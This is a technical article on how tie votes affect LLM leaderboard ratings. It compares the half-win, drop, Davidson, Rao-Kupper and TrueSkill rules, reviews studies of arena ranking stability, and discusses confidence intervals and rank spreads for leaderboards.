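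The half-win rule uses every vote and needs no extra parameter. Its ratings are easy to interpret because they predict the average score a model would get if a tie were worth half a point. Lin and colleagues use this rule, adding 0.5 to each model's number of wins over the other for a tie. But the rule treats a tie as evidence of equal strength, and the arena votes in the previous section cast doubt on that. It also makes models look closer in strength than their decisive battles suggest. For example, A wins three times as often as it loses, but its half-win strength is only 1.5 times C's.

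The half-win rule has the technical weakness of assigning no probability to a tie. A formula that treats A's score of 0.60 as 60 wins in 100 battles gives a standard error of 0.049. The correct figure is 0.030, because 60 of the battles were ties, and a tie's score of 0.5 is much closer to the average than a win's or a loss's. Resampling the original votes and refitting the strengths each time, as LMSYS did, avoids this mistake.

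*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* therefore treats the half-win rule as a heuristic and recommends a model with an explicit probability for ties. The two classic models of this kind make different assumptions about what a tie is.

### Davidson's tie term

Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, adds a third term to the denominator. For A against C:

- P(A wins) = θ_A / (θ_A + θ_C + ν√(θ_A θ_C))
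- P(C wins) = θ_C / (θ_A + θ_C + ν√(θ_A θ_C))
- P(tie) = ν√(θ_A θ_C) / (θ_A + θ_C + ν√(θ_A θ_C))

The number ν, estimated from the data, sets how common ties are. At ν = 0 there are none, and the rating model becomes Bradley-Terry. Two equally strong models tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and ties become less likely as their strengths move apart. The ratio of A's wins to its losses against C is still θ_A/θ_C, so the strengths mean the same thing as in Bradley-Terry for battles that have a winner.

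This puts A, B and D in the same order as the half-win rule, although it looks very different. In the product of the probabilities of all A's results, each win contributes one factor of θ_A to the numerator, and each tie contributes √θ_A, which is half a factor. The denominators depend only on how many battles A played. A's record therefore affects its estimated strength only through its wins plus half its ties.

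At the best fit, the expected score must equal the actual score. Writing x for θ_A/θ_C, this means

actual score = (x + ½ν√x) / (x + 1 + ν√x)

The right-hand side rises with x for every value of ν. All three models have the same ν and the same opponent, so the one with the highest score has the highest strength, and the order is B, A, D. Here ν is about 0.75, and the strengths relative to C are 1.75 for A, 2.35 for B and 1.70 for D.

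Unlike the half-win rule, Davidson's model predicts ties, so we can check those predictions against the data. In this example, it predicts that A, B and D will each tie 26% or 27% of their battles with C, but the real shares are 60%, 10% and 9%. One value of ν can't account for A tying so much more often than B and D. The next section covers proposals to give each pair its own tendency to tie.

### The Rao-Kupper threshold

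P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that voters notice a difference only when it is large enough. Each model has to overcome a handicap to win, and if neither does, the result is a tie:

- P(A wins) = θ_A / (θ_A + κθ_C)
- P(C wins) = θ_C / (κθ_A + θ_C)
- P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(C wins)

The number κ is at least 1, and when κ = 1 the model is again Bradley-Terry. In the example, κ is about 1.78, which corresponds to 100 points on the Elo scale. A's chance of winning outright is therefore the same as its Bradley-Terry chance of beating an opponent rated 100 points above C.

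Subtracting the two fractions from 1 and simplifying gives

P(tie) = (κ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(C wins)

Apart from the constant, then, a tie has the same effect on the estimated strengths as one whole win plus one whole loss. The half-win rule counts half of each, and the drop rule counts neither. A's record of 30-10-60 becomes 90 wins and 70 losses. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best estimate of x satisfies

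(wins + ties) / (losses + ties) = x(x + κ) / (κx + 1)

The right-hand side rises with x, so models that share an opponent rank by the ratio on the left. This ratio is 90/70 = 1.29 for A, 70/40 = 1.75 for B and 64/45 = 1.42 for D, so the order is B, D, A.

A falls from first under the drop rule to last. Its 60 ties count as strong evidence that it is close to C, and its good record in the other 40 battles doesn't outweigh them. This is reasonable if a tie vote means the voter saw no difference, but hard to defend if the ties are both-bad votes or if each answer was better in its own way. It would also be wrong if A's battles happened to involve easier questions than B's.

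The two tie models also disagree about how quickly ties become rarer as the gap between models grows. With the values of ν and κ that fit the example:

| Rating gap | Ties, Davidson | Ties, Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 27% | 28% |
| 200 points | 24% | 21% |
| 400 points | 18% | 10% |

The two analyses of arena votes in the previous section don't settle which model is more realistic. One found little link between ties and closeness, which fits Davidson's model better, while the other fits a steeper decline in ties as the gap between systems widens.

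### TrueSkill's draw margin

Microsoft developed TrueSkill to match players of online games. It assumes that a player's performance in each game is the player's skill plus normally distributed noise. If the two performances differ by more than a fixed draw margin, the player with the higher one wins. Otherwise the game is a draw. The draw margin works like Rao and Kupper's threshold, but the noise has a slightly different distribution.

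TrueSkill differs mainly in tracking the uncertainty of each skill estimate. With the usual settings, a newcomer has an estimated skill of 25 with a standard deviation of 8.33, and the draw margin is set so that a tenth of games between equals end in a draw. If two newcomers draw, both estimates stay at 25, but the standard deviations fall to 6.46. If one of them wins, the winner's estimate rises to 29.4 and the loser's falls to 20.6, but the standard deviations fall only to 7.17. A draw reduces the uncertainty more because it limits the difference between the two performances to a narrow band, while a win shows only which was higher.

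TrueSkill's treatment of draws works well when a draw means that two performances were close. When a draw means something else, TrueSkill's uncertainty about the ratings shrinks without good reason. Like Elo, TrueSkill updates its estimates one game at a time. Fitting its win, loss and draw probabilities to all 300 battles in the example at once gives the order B, D, A, the same as Rao-Kupper.

### Why the rules can disagree

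These are the ratings in the example, in Elo points above C:

| Rule | A | B | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 191 | 120 | 74 | A, B, D |
| Half-win | 70 | 108 | 67 | B, A, D |
| Davidson | 97 | 149 | 92 | B, A, D |
| Rao-Kupper | 61 | 133 | 85 | B, D, A |

B ranks above D in every row, and only A's position changes. B has more wins than D and fewer losses, so no sensible treatment of ties could put D ahead. A has fewer wins than either, but also fewer losses. If we treat wins and losses as separate criteria, the three records form a partial order in which B is better than D and A is incomparable to both. That order has three linear extensions, and the rules produce all three. Choosing a tie rule therefore means choosing how much avoiding a loss is worth compared with a win.

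Counting each tie as c wins and c losses puts these rules on a single scale. The drop rule sets c to 0, the half-win rule sets it to ½, and c = 1 gives the Rao-Kupper order. A falls behind B when c is above 0.19 and behind D when c is above 0.55. Under the half-win rule, A therefore leads D by only half a point in 100 battles.

With so few battles, chance alone could explain that gap and most of the others. But more votes wouldn't make the rules agree. If each model played 100,000 battles with the same proportions of wins, losses and ties, the ratings would be far more precise, but each rule would still rank the models in the same order.

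The rules must agree when nobody votes for a tie. They must also rank models in the same order if the models face the same opponent equally often and tie equally often, because a model with more wins then has fewer losses. For example, if two models each have 100 battles against that opponent and 20 ties, every rule ranks the one with 50 wins and 30 losses above the one with 45 wins and 35 losses.

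The half-win rule and Davidson's model give the same ranking whenever every pair of models meets the same number of times. Both then rank the models by total score, even when some tie far more often than others. As in the example, this is because a stronger model has a higher expected score against the same opponents in both systems, and expected scores must match actual ones. Lin and colleagues' fact-checking arena comes fairly close to this case, with roughly 104 battles per pair on average, so switching to Davidson's model would probably change little in their ranking.

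### Uneven match-ups

This agreement breaks down when models face different opponents. Suppose that models E, F and G play these battles:

| Battle | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins/losses | Half-win odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E against C | 12 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 15/6 = 2.5 |
| F against E | 12 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 15/6 = 2.5 |
| G against C | 16 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 18/3 = 6 |

F never meets C, so the two can only be compared through E. Under the drop rule, F is 4 × 4 = 16 times as strong as C, and so is G. Davidson's model also rates F and G equally, and with ν = 1 it reproduces all three records exactly. The half-win rule makes F 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as strong as C and G only 6 times, so it ranks F above G.

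The gap is small, about 7 Elo points, but comes entirely from the schedule. Counting ties as half-wins shrinks large differences in strength more than small ones. F's advantage over C consists of two moderate steps and G's of one large step, so G's rating drops more. A model tested mainly against much weaker opponents can therefore be rated lower than an equally strong one tested against close rivals.

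When two models are unevenly matched, a tie under the half-win rule raises the weaker model's rating and lowers the stronger one's. Under the drop rule, the tie changes neither rating. So if an arena often pairs a new model with the current leaders, and many of those battles end in ties for reasons unrelated to strength, the half-win rule will overrate the new model.

No tie rule helps if the votes contradict each other, because all these systems place the models on one line. They can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They also can't represent A tying exactly with B, and B with C, while A clearly differs from C. Before fitting any ratings, *Prompt Perturbation* rewords each prompt several times, has a language model judge the answers to every version, and discards the versions whose results contain too many cycles.

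### Ties between right and wrong answers

Some evaluations have an objective standard, so they can treat different kinds of tie differently. Scorio compares models on questions that each answers correctly or incorrectly, so two models can tie by both being right or both being wrong. Its Elo function lets users skip all ties or treat them all as draws. The default, "correct_draw_only", evidently counts a draw only when both models are right.

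This choice affects the ratings unless the models are already rated equally. If a model rated 1200 and one rated 1000 both fail a very hard question, treating the result as a draw takes 8.3 points from the higher-rated model at K = 32. Skipping the question leaves both ratings unchanged. Skipping seems preferable because a question that both models fail gives little evidence about which is better. The same argument applies to a question so easy that both models answer it correctly, but the default setting still takes 8.3 points from the higher-rated model.

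### Arena's current method

According to its *FAQ*, Arena (formerly LMArena) uses Bradley-Terry as its rating system because the method has a long record with paired comparisons, is efficient to compute, and makes it easy to add other features. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

The extra features add terms to the rating gap before Bradley-Terry converts it into a probability. Arena uses them to adjust for style, so that a model gains less from, say, writing longer answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more adjustments, one for a bias towards the answer on the left and one for the advantage a model has when the earlier part of the conversation came from its own company's models.

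Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to the kinds of battle that appear more often. This matters because the schedule is uneven. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), most public models have about the same chance of selection, but new and leading models may appear more often. Arena says the weights keep its scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. They should bring the half-win ranking closer to a ranking by average score against all opponents, and so closer to Davidson's. But weighting battles doesn't determine which tie rule is right, because A, B and D already had equal schedules and the rules still produced three different orders.

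The treatment of ties is the least clear part of the published method. The FAQ, the changelog and the policy don't specify whether the half-win rule of 2023 still applies. Arena's post on extensions of Bradley-Terry defines each result as 0 or 1, with no value for a tie. The package page for LMArena's current code doesn't give one either, and the announcement didn't mention both-bad votes. A reader of the leaderboard would have to read the open-source code to find out how ties are scored now. Arena probably still uses the half-win rule, since nothing on these pages suggests that it has dropped it.

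Readers need to know how ties are counted to interpret the rating gaps between models. In the package's example, which uses votes released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with a rating of 1124, followed by an earlier preview of the same model with 1098. This 26-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 0.54 for the leader. If ties count as half a win and make up 35% of the votes, the leader wins 36% of battles between the two and loses 29%. If ties were dropped instead, the same results would produce a gap of about 40 points.

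Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and on May 12 it began counting the votes from these battles. Users can skip the vote, and Arena leaves out skipped votes, so every vote it counts from these battles is a win for one model. If the half-win rule still applies to ordinary battles, the leaderboard now combines it with something close to the drop rule.

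How much this matters depends on what people do when they see no difference. Suppose everyone who would have voted for a tie skips instead, and half the battles of A and B against C now come from converted chats. A keeps 70 of its 100 results, and its score rises from 0.60 to 0.64. B keeps 95, and its score rises only from 0.65 to 0.66. If more than 62.5% of the battles came from converted chats, A would overtake B, although neither model had changed. If people instead picked an answer at random, the extra wins and losses would cancel out, and the scores would stay the same on average.

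Leaving out ties widens the gaps between models, and the adjustment for left-hand bias doesn't correct this because it adds the same amount to the left-hand model's advantage in every converted chat. Arena could correct it by estimating a separate scale for converted chats, or it could publish how many votes come from them and how many users skip. The changelog gives neither number. According to the changelog, these chats contain longer and harder prompts and more programming, so the rankings may also shift for reasons unrelated to ties.

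## How much tie rules change arena rankings

Tie rules produced three different orders in the constructed example partly because model A tied in 60% of its battles, while the other two models tied in about 10%. Real chatbots seem to differ much less in how often they tie. When researchers tried several tie rules on more than a million arena votes, the top of the ranking barely changed.

### Thirty configurations on one set of votes

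*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted 30 configurations of rating models to the same Chatbot Arena data from September 2024. The data contained 1,374,996 battles between 129 chatbots, and 20.4% were ties. Six configurations used Bradley-Terry, three with the half-win rule and three with the drop rule. Twelve used Rao-Kupper and twelve used Davidson, with various extensions.

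Reports differ on whether ties make up a fifth of votes or over a third. The higher figure comes from the project's conference slides, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), which don't explain the difference. It may include both-bad votes, though this is only a guess. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) left these votes out of a later Arena dataset, and ties made up 17.8% of the remaining 108,568 votes. The full dataset has about 140,000 votes, judging by its name. If all the missing votes were both-bad votes, these and the ties would together make up about 36% of the full dataset.

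### A separate tendency to tie for each chatbot

The original Rao-Kupper model has one threshold, κ, for every pair of chatbots. Ameli and colleagues found that a single threshold couldn't account for the variation in tie rates between pairs. A separate threshold for each of the 3,455 pairs in the data would risk overfitting, so they built each pair's threshold from contributions by its two chatbots, in what they call a factored tie model.

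In the simplest form of the model, each chatbot has one number for its tendency to tie, and the logarithm of κ for a pair is the sum of their two numbers. If chatbots P, Q and R are equally strong and their numbers are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, P and Q tie in 24% of their battles, P and R in 34%, and Q and R in 38%. Ameli and colleagues chose to add the numbers because multiplying them would let one chatbot with a very low number suppress ties against every opponent.

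Their actual version is more complicated. Each chatbot has k numbers, and each number is multiplied by a fixed constant belonging to the opponent:

ln κ for A and B = g_A · φ_B + g_B · φ_A

Here g_A is A's list of k numbers, φ_A is its list of constants, and the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the products. The constants come from a cosine formula and depend only on a chatbot's position in the list of competitors. The same construction replaces the logarithm of ν in Davidson's model.

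To measure the error, Ameli and colleagues multiplied each pair's predicted tie rate by its number of battles and compared the result with the actual number of ties. They then took the root of the average squared difference, giving more weight to pairs with more battles. An error of 100 therefore means that predictions for heavily tested pairs were typically off by about 100 ties. They also fitted each configuration to 90% of the data and tested it on the other 10%. These are the results without any other extensions:

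| Rating model | Parameters | Tie error, data used for fitting | Tie error, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, one shared threshold | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Rao-Kupper, k = 1 | 258 | 99.2 | 74.3 |
| Rao-Kupper, k = 10 | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Rao-Kupper, k = 20 | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |
| Davidson, one shared tie parameter | 130 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| Davidson, k = 1 | 258 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
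| Davidson, k = 10 | 1,419 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| Davidson, k = 20 | 2,709 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

The last two columns cover different battles, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

Ameli and colleagues' tables don't support the claim in their introduction and conclusion that the factored model reduces errors by "two orders of magnitude", or about a hundredfold. For Rao-Kupper, the error on the data used for fitting falls about sixfold, from 103.5 to 16.8. On held-out data, the version with k = 20 is hardly better than the original, which is a clear sign of overfitting. The version with k = 10 does much better but only halves the error.

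An appendix reports an improvement of "one to two orders of magnitude" for a different quantity, each chatbot's overall win and loss rates. This is an easier test because errors for individual pairs can cancel out in a chatbot's total, and a rating model with separate tie parameters for each chatbot can match each one's total number of ties almost automatically.

The gain in predicting a single vote is also small. The average log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, falls from 1.0095 with the original Rao-Kupper model to 1.0050 with the k = 20 version. With k = 1 it rises to 1.0106 despite the extra parameters, which can happen because the cosine constants prevent that version from reproducing a single shared threshold. The simple sum of two tendencies would include the shared threshold as a special case, so it might be a better choice when there is little data.

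### What happened to the ranking

Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from all 30 configurations and found Kendall correlations of 0.96 to 1 between them. A correlation of 0.96 means that two rankings order about 2% of the pairs differently, or roughly 165 of 8,256.

Two rankings can be highly correlated and still disagree about the winner. If first and second place swapped, third and fourth swapped, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.98. A chart of 12 of the rankings is more informative. It includes the half-win rule, the drop rule and the original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. The top places were stable across all 12, while chatbots further down moved more.

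The likely reason is that chatbots tied at similar rates. The previous section showed that the rules must agree when models face the same opponent equally often and tie equally often. Among the top 25 chatbots, most pairs tied between about 15% and 40% of the time. A chatbot's overall tie rate should vary less than this because it is an average over many opponents.

More flexible tie terms fit the data better, but they change what a tie implies about strength. If every pair has its own ν in Davidson's model, ν can match the pair's tie rate exactly, whatever the strengths of the two chatbots. Ties then provide no information about strength, and the best estimates are the same as under the drop rule. In the constructed example, this puts A back in first place. Giving each pair its own κ in Rao-Kupper also puts A first, with ratings of 117 for A, 109 for B and 67 for D. Someone who adopts a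 flexible tie model to make better use of ties may therefore come close to ignoring them.

The real rankings show traces of this. Stoica and colleagues' slides include a diagram that places similar rankings side by side. The ten configurations without covariance, an extension described below, appear in this order:

1. Davidson with k = 1, 10 and 20
2. Bradley-Terry with the drop rule
3. the original Davidson model
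4. Bradley-Terry with the half-win rule
5. Rao-Kupper with k = 20, 10 and 1, then the original Rao-Kupper model

This is close to the previous section's scale, which runs from the drop rule through the half-win rule to Rao-Kupper. The differences are small but in the direction the formulas imply.

Adding covariance to the rating model changed the order more than the tie terms did. In this extension, which follows the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each chatbot's performance varies around its average, and two chatbots' performances can vary together. The model divides the gap between two chatbots' averages by the standard deviation of the difference in their performances, so the same gap can mean a near-certain win in one pair and a close contest in another. The rankings clustered by whether a configuration included covariance and by how complex it was.

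Adding covariance changed the rankings most but barely affected how well they predicted new results. Under the half-win rule, the most complex version reduced the error in predicted wins from 29.7 to 17.4 on the data used for fitting, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on held-out data. Under the drop rule, the held-out error rose slightly, from 30.0 to 30.4.

### Crowded leaderboards

Changing the tie rule left the top places stable in 2024, but it may not on newer leaderboards, because the rule matters more when ratings are closer together. Suppose two chatbots each play 100 games against the same opponent. The first has 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties, and the second has 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties. If a tie counts as half a win, both score 0.55. If ties are dropped, the second leads by 6 Elo points.

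A shift of 6 points, once a small gap, could have moved a top-50 model by about six places on Arena's leaderboard in May 2026. Moondra and colleagues report that on May 4, only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's website, which is an average of about one point between neighbours. (They give the leader a 0.53 chance of beating the model in 50th place, but the Elo formula gives 0.57.) Refitting the 2026 votes under the drop, half-win, Davidson and Rao-Kupper rules would show how many places actually change.

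### Changing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues showed that removing a few votes can also change the top of a ranking. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) built on this work in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looking for the smallest set of votes that would change the leader.

The search starts by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. For each vote, Oyarhoseini and colleagues estimate how much removing it would change the gap between two chatbots. A vote matters more if its result was surprising and if there is little other evidence about the two chatbots. They then remove the most influential votes, refit the ratings and check whether the order has changed. They also try reversing votes and adding new ones.

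Like LMArena's original code, they apply the half-win rule by duplicating every vote and turning a tie into one win for each chatbot.

| Dataset | Votes | Removals that change first place | Reversals that change first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, language models as judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
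| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

These numbers mostly reflect how close the top two were. In the first dataset they were almost level, so a different tie rule could easily have changed the leader too. If a fifth of the votes were ties, switching from the half-win rule to the drop rule would remove about 11,500 votes. The effects of those votes would largely cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel to within three votes.

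The search looks for the worst case, so it doesn't measure ordinary error. Removing or reversing 30 votes at random hardly affected the ranking, but reversing the 30 most influential votes lowered the Kendall correlation with the original ranking to about 0.985. That is equivalent to reversing the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs in the first dataset, a smaller share than the largest disagreement among Ameli and colleagues' configurations.

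Readers could also have identified some of these close rankings from confidence intervals. In the first dataset, removing two votes was enough to swap the chatbots in 22nd and 23rd place. It took 19 removals to put the chatbot originally in 23rd place so far ahead that their 95% intervals no longer overlapped.

Removing a whole chatbot changed the rankings much more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential one, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 others changed places, one of them by ten places. This can happen without any manipulation, because arenas retire old models. Deliberate manipulation can have a larger effect. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that tactics such as insincere voting or entering copies of other models could each raise a chatbot by up to 15 to 20 places.

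### Choosing a different rating algorithm

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares Bradley-Terry and Elo with two other algorithms, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko resembles Elo but also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. In the Markov chain method, imaginary people move between chatbots, usually to the winner of a battle, and the chatbots are ranked by how often they are visited.

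On 244,978 Chatbot Arena battles among 57 chatbots, Elo's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the Bradley-Terry ranking, and the Glicko and Markov chain rankings each had a correlation of 0.81 with it. The lowest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.74, for Elo and the Markov chain. For roughly bell-shaped ratings, a Spearman correlation of 0.94 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.8, so even the rankings from the most similar algorithms here seem to have differed far more than those from Ameli and colleagues' tie rules.

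Much of the disagreement probably arises because some chatbots had far more battles than others, with counts ranging from 954 to 30,416. In a second dataset, where 11 models each had between 501 and 529 battles, the correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

Tie rules may also be part of the explanation. Daynauth and colleagues count a tie as half a win in their Elo and Glicko formulas, but their Bradley-Terry formula counts only wins. If they left ties out of the Bradley-Terry fit, their comparison changes both the algorithm and the tie rule.

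The tests by Daynauth and colleagues don't identify one best algorithm. On the Arena data, when most voters preferred one chatbot to a second and the second to a third, Bradley-Terry kept all three in that order in 77% of cases, compared with 68% for Elo. But Elo predicted the results of held-out battles better, with an accuracy score of 0.90 against 0.82. They still advise against Elo because its rankings remained unstable even when averaged over more than 1,000 random orders of the battles. They recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven schedules.

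### Mixing languages and tasks

The largest ranking changes came from changing whose votes were counted. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate Bradley-Terry rankings to votes from different languages, language families and tasks, counting each tie as half a win. The data covered 52 models and 116 languages. Across language families, the top five models in the overall ranking moved an average of 5 to 14 places from their overall positions. Grok-4, one of the five, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages.

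Some of this movement is noise. Moondra and colleagues ranked groups with as few as 50 votes, where one or two lost battles can move a model a long way. They also tested each ranking on the votes they had used to fit it, which makes small groups look more consistent than they are. However, ratings were much more spread out within language groups than within random groups of votes, so language probably matters. Rankings for separate tasks were closer to the overall ranking.

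Their other evidence of disagreement is weaker. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another voter chose the opposite winner for the same pair. But this would also happen if everyone had the same tastes and the better model in each pair won 64% of the time. They also show that five rankings together fit over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking fits 21% at the same standard. A vote counts if any of the five rankings fits it, so disagreement between the rankings raises the total. A ranking with wide gaps and its reverse would together fit every vote.

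Tie rules can change the mix of languages. Suppose two languages supply 100 votes each, and 40 are ties in the first but 10 in the second. The drop rule leaves 60 votes from the first and 90 from the second, so the second language's share of the votes rises from 50% to 60%. A change in the ranking could then reflect the preferences of that language's voters, even if ties carry no information about the models' strength.

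Dividing the votes by language and task avoids this mixing but leaves many models without direct comparisons. In Moondra and colleagues' example of creative writing in Italian, a Llama 4 model beat a GPT-4.1 model, and o3 beat an experimental Nova model, but nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. As with the four items in the first section, these two results allow six rankings. Bradley-Terry still produced only one, which put Llama first, then o3, Nova and GPT-4.1.

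## Leaderboards that leave some models unordered

A leaderboard could publish the partial order itself instead of choosing one of the six rankings that fit the Italian results. The main reasons to leave models unordered are that the data may be too noisy to separate them or that each model may be better on a different criterion. More data can fix the noise, but it can't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed.

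### Confidence intervals and rank spreads

A leaderboard that fits ratings to votes can also calculate a confidence interval for each rating. Ranking one model above another only if its whole interval is higher gives an interval order. Arena uses these intervals to publish two figures for each model. The raw rank is the model's place when Arena sorts all models by rating, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank the model could have:

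- best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower end is above this model's upper end
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

Arena's formula for the worst rank leaves out the word "other". Taken literally, it counts every model against itself, because the upper end of an interval is always above its lower end. Every worst rank would then be one too high, so the last of ten models could rank 11th.

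LMArena's package example, which uses the votes released in July 2025, lists intervals for ten models. The ratings are long out of date, but they are useful for showing the arithmetic. The spreads below compare these ten models only:

| Raw rank | Model | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1117.61–1130.53 | 1–1 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1082.00–1113.77 | 2–6 |
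| 3 | Grok 4 | 1078.44–1108.25 | 2–8 |
| 4 | o3 | 1072.86–1085.92 | 2–9 |
| 5 | ChatGPT-4o | 1071.33–1084.94 | 2–9 |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1064.55–1085.05 | 2–10 |
| 7 | DeepSeek R1 | 1067.19–1081.78 | 3–10 |
| 8 | Grok 3 preview | 1063.70–1078.85 | 3–10 |
| 9 | Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1059.38–1075.04 | 4–10 |
| 10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1055.31–1067.22 | 6–10 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro lies entirely above the March preview, so the March preview's best rank is 2. Its worst rank is 6, because five models have upper ends above 1082 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o3, ChatGPT-4o and the May preview). DeepSeek R1's upper end is slightly lower, at 1081.78. DeepSeek R1's best rank is 3, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and the March preview both lie entirely above it.

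The score intervals of the March preview and DeepSeek R1 therefore don't overlap, but their rank spreads, 2–6 and 3–10, do. Arena would call these two models tied because it uses overlap in rank spreads to define a tie. The same rule ties the March preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, because both spreads include rank 6, although almost 15 points separate their score intervals. The score intervals order 17 of the 45 pairs, while the rank spreads order only the nine pairs that include Gemini 2.5 Pro.

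This happens because a rank spread describes one model at a time, giving the range of places it takes in the linear extensions of the interval order. Among the three incidents from MIT's tracker, for example, the airplane incident can come first or second and the warehouse incident second or third, but they can't both be second in the same ranking. Similarly, the March preview can be sixth, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is then seventh or lower. Rank spreads show how high or low one model might rank, but readers comparing two models should look at the score intervals.

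Intervals can't represent every partial order. If A's interval is above B's and C's is above D's, then A's must also be above D's when B's reaches higher than D's, and C's must be above B's otherwise. So no set of intervals could represent the Italian results, in which one model beat a second, a third beat a fourth, and nobody compared models across the two pairs.

### Correcting for many comparisons

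Two models can be distinguishable even when the intervals for their ratings overlap. Neuhof and Benjamini's refit of the July 2025 votes gives Mistral Small 3.1 an interval from 899.89 to 920.29 and Magistral Medium one from 878.45 to 902.55. These overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference separated the two models. Requiring intervals not to overlap is too cautious here because it allows for one rating being far too high and the other far too low at the same time, which is unlikely.

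For a whole leaderboard, the opposite error is the bigger worry. Forty-five models form 990 pairs, and with so many comparisons, some models will seem different by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini correct for this in three steps:

1. For each model, test whether each of the other 44 is better, and separately whether each is worse.
2. Apply Holm's correction to each set of 44 tests. The strongest result must pass a threshold 44 times as strict as usual, the next one 43 times as strict, and so on until a result fails.
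3. The best rank is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better. The worst rank is 45 minus the number that are significantly worse.

Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals match Arena's rank spreads for 23 of the 45 models and are wider for 21. For Claude Sonnet 4, the range grows from 27–32 to 25–35. (They describe all the changed intervals as wider, but their table shows that Magistral Medium's shrinks from 43–45 to 44–45.) Arena's spreads therefore seem a reasonable approximation. The overlap rule is cautious, which partly makes up for the missing correction. If two intervals of equal width just touch and their errors are independent, a lead that large would occur by chance only about once in 360 comparisons between equal models.

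Each corrected interval is valid on its own, but the intervals may not all be valid at once, a distinction that *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also draws. If each of 45 intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true rank, about two will miss on average. A reader who looks only at the top model needs intervals that are all valid together, because a model is more likely to be at the top if luck has raised its score.

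People also check leaderboards repeatedly as results arrive, and each check is another chance to see a false difference. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) proposes rank intervals that remain valid at every check, and tests them on a leaderboard of 395 models. Each interval comes from counting the models that are clearly better or worse than a given model, so it can miss that model's true rank only if at least one of those judgments is wrong. The same guarantee can therefore cover both the intervals and the partial order.

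Many researchers instead resample the test questions and record the range of ranks that each model takes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) does this for systems that identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and treats the systems at the top of its leaderboard as indistinguishable. But this method can fail when models are truly tied. If three models tie for first place, each one's true rank is the whole range from 1 to 3, so a valid interval must include all of it. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, resampled intervals did so only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the corrected tests. This is probably because resampling starts from the observed gap between two models, even if that gap arose by chance.

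*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* also uses paired tests, which compare two systems on the same questions and so remove the noise from some questions being harder than others. The paper reports that systems with non-overlapping intervals often did not differ significantly in the paired test. This shouldn't happen if both methods use the same confidence level, because the uncertainty of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two systems' separate uncertainties. A stricter threshold for the paired tests might explain it.

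### Predicting ranks on a new task

A model's rank on a particular task can be hard to predict even when the confidence interval for its average score is narrow. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore calculate a confidence interval for the model's rank on each task and merge these into a prediction interval for its rank on a new task of the same kind. More data on each task narrows the confidence intervals, but the prediction interval stays wide if the model's true rank varies from task to task.

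The method was tested on TabArena, where 44 models make predictions from 51 tabular datasets. Each model has 51 rank intervals, one for each dataset. The method ignores the 12 lowest lower ends and the 12 highest upper ends, and the prediction interval runs from the lowest remaining lower end to the highest remaining upper end. In simulations, the width of such intervals hardly changed as the number of tasks grew, while intervals that covered every task's range kept widening.

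With the settings that Neuhof and Benjamini use for TabArena, an interval is only guaranteed to have at least a 45% chance of containing a model's rank on a new dataset. In simulations without ties or correlated models, the intervals contained the rank between 73% and 99% of the time. To guarantee 90%, with 5% allowed for errors within tasks and 5% for differences between tasks, each model's interval would have to run from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end across all 51 datasets. A reader who is used to 95% intervals could easily trust the published ones too much.

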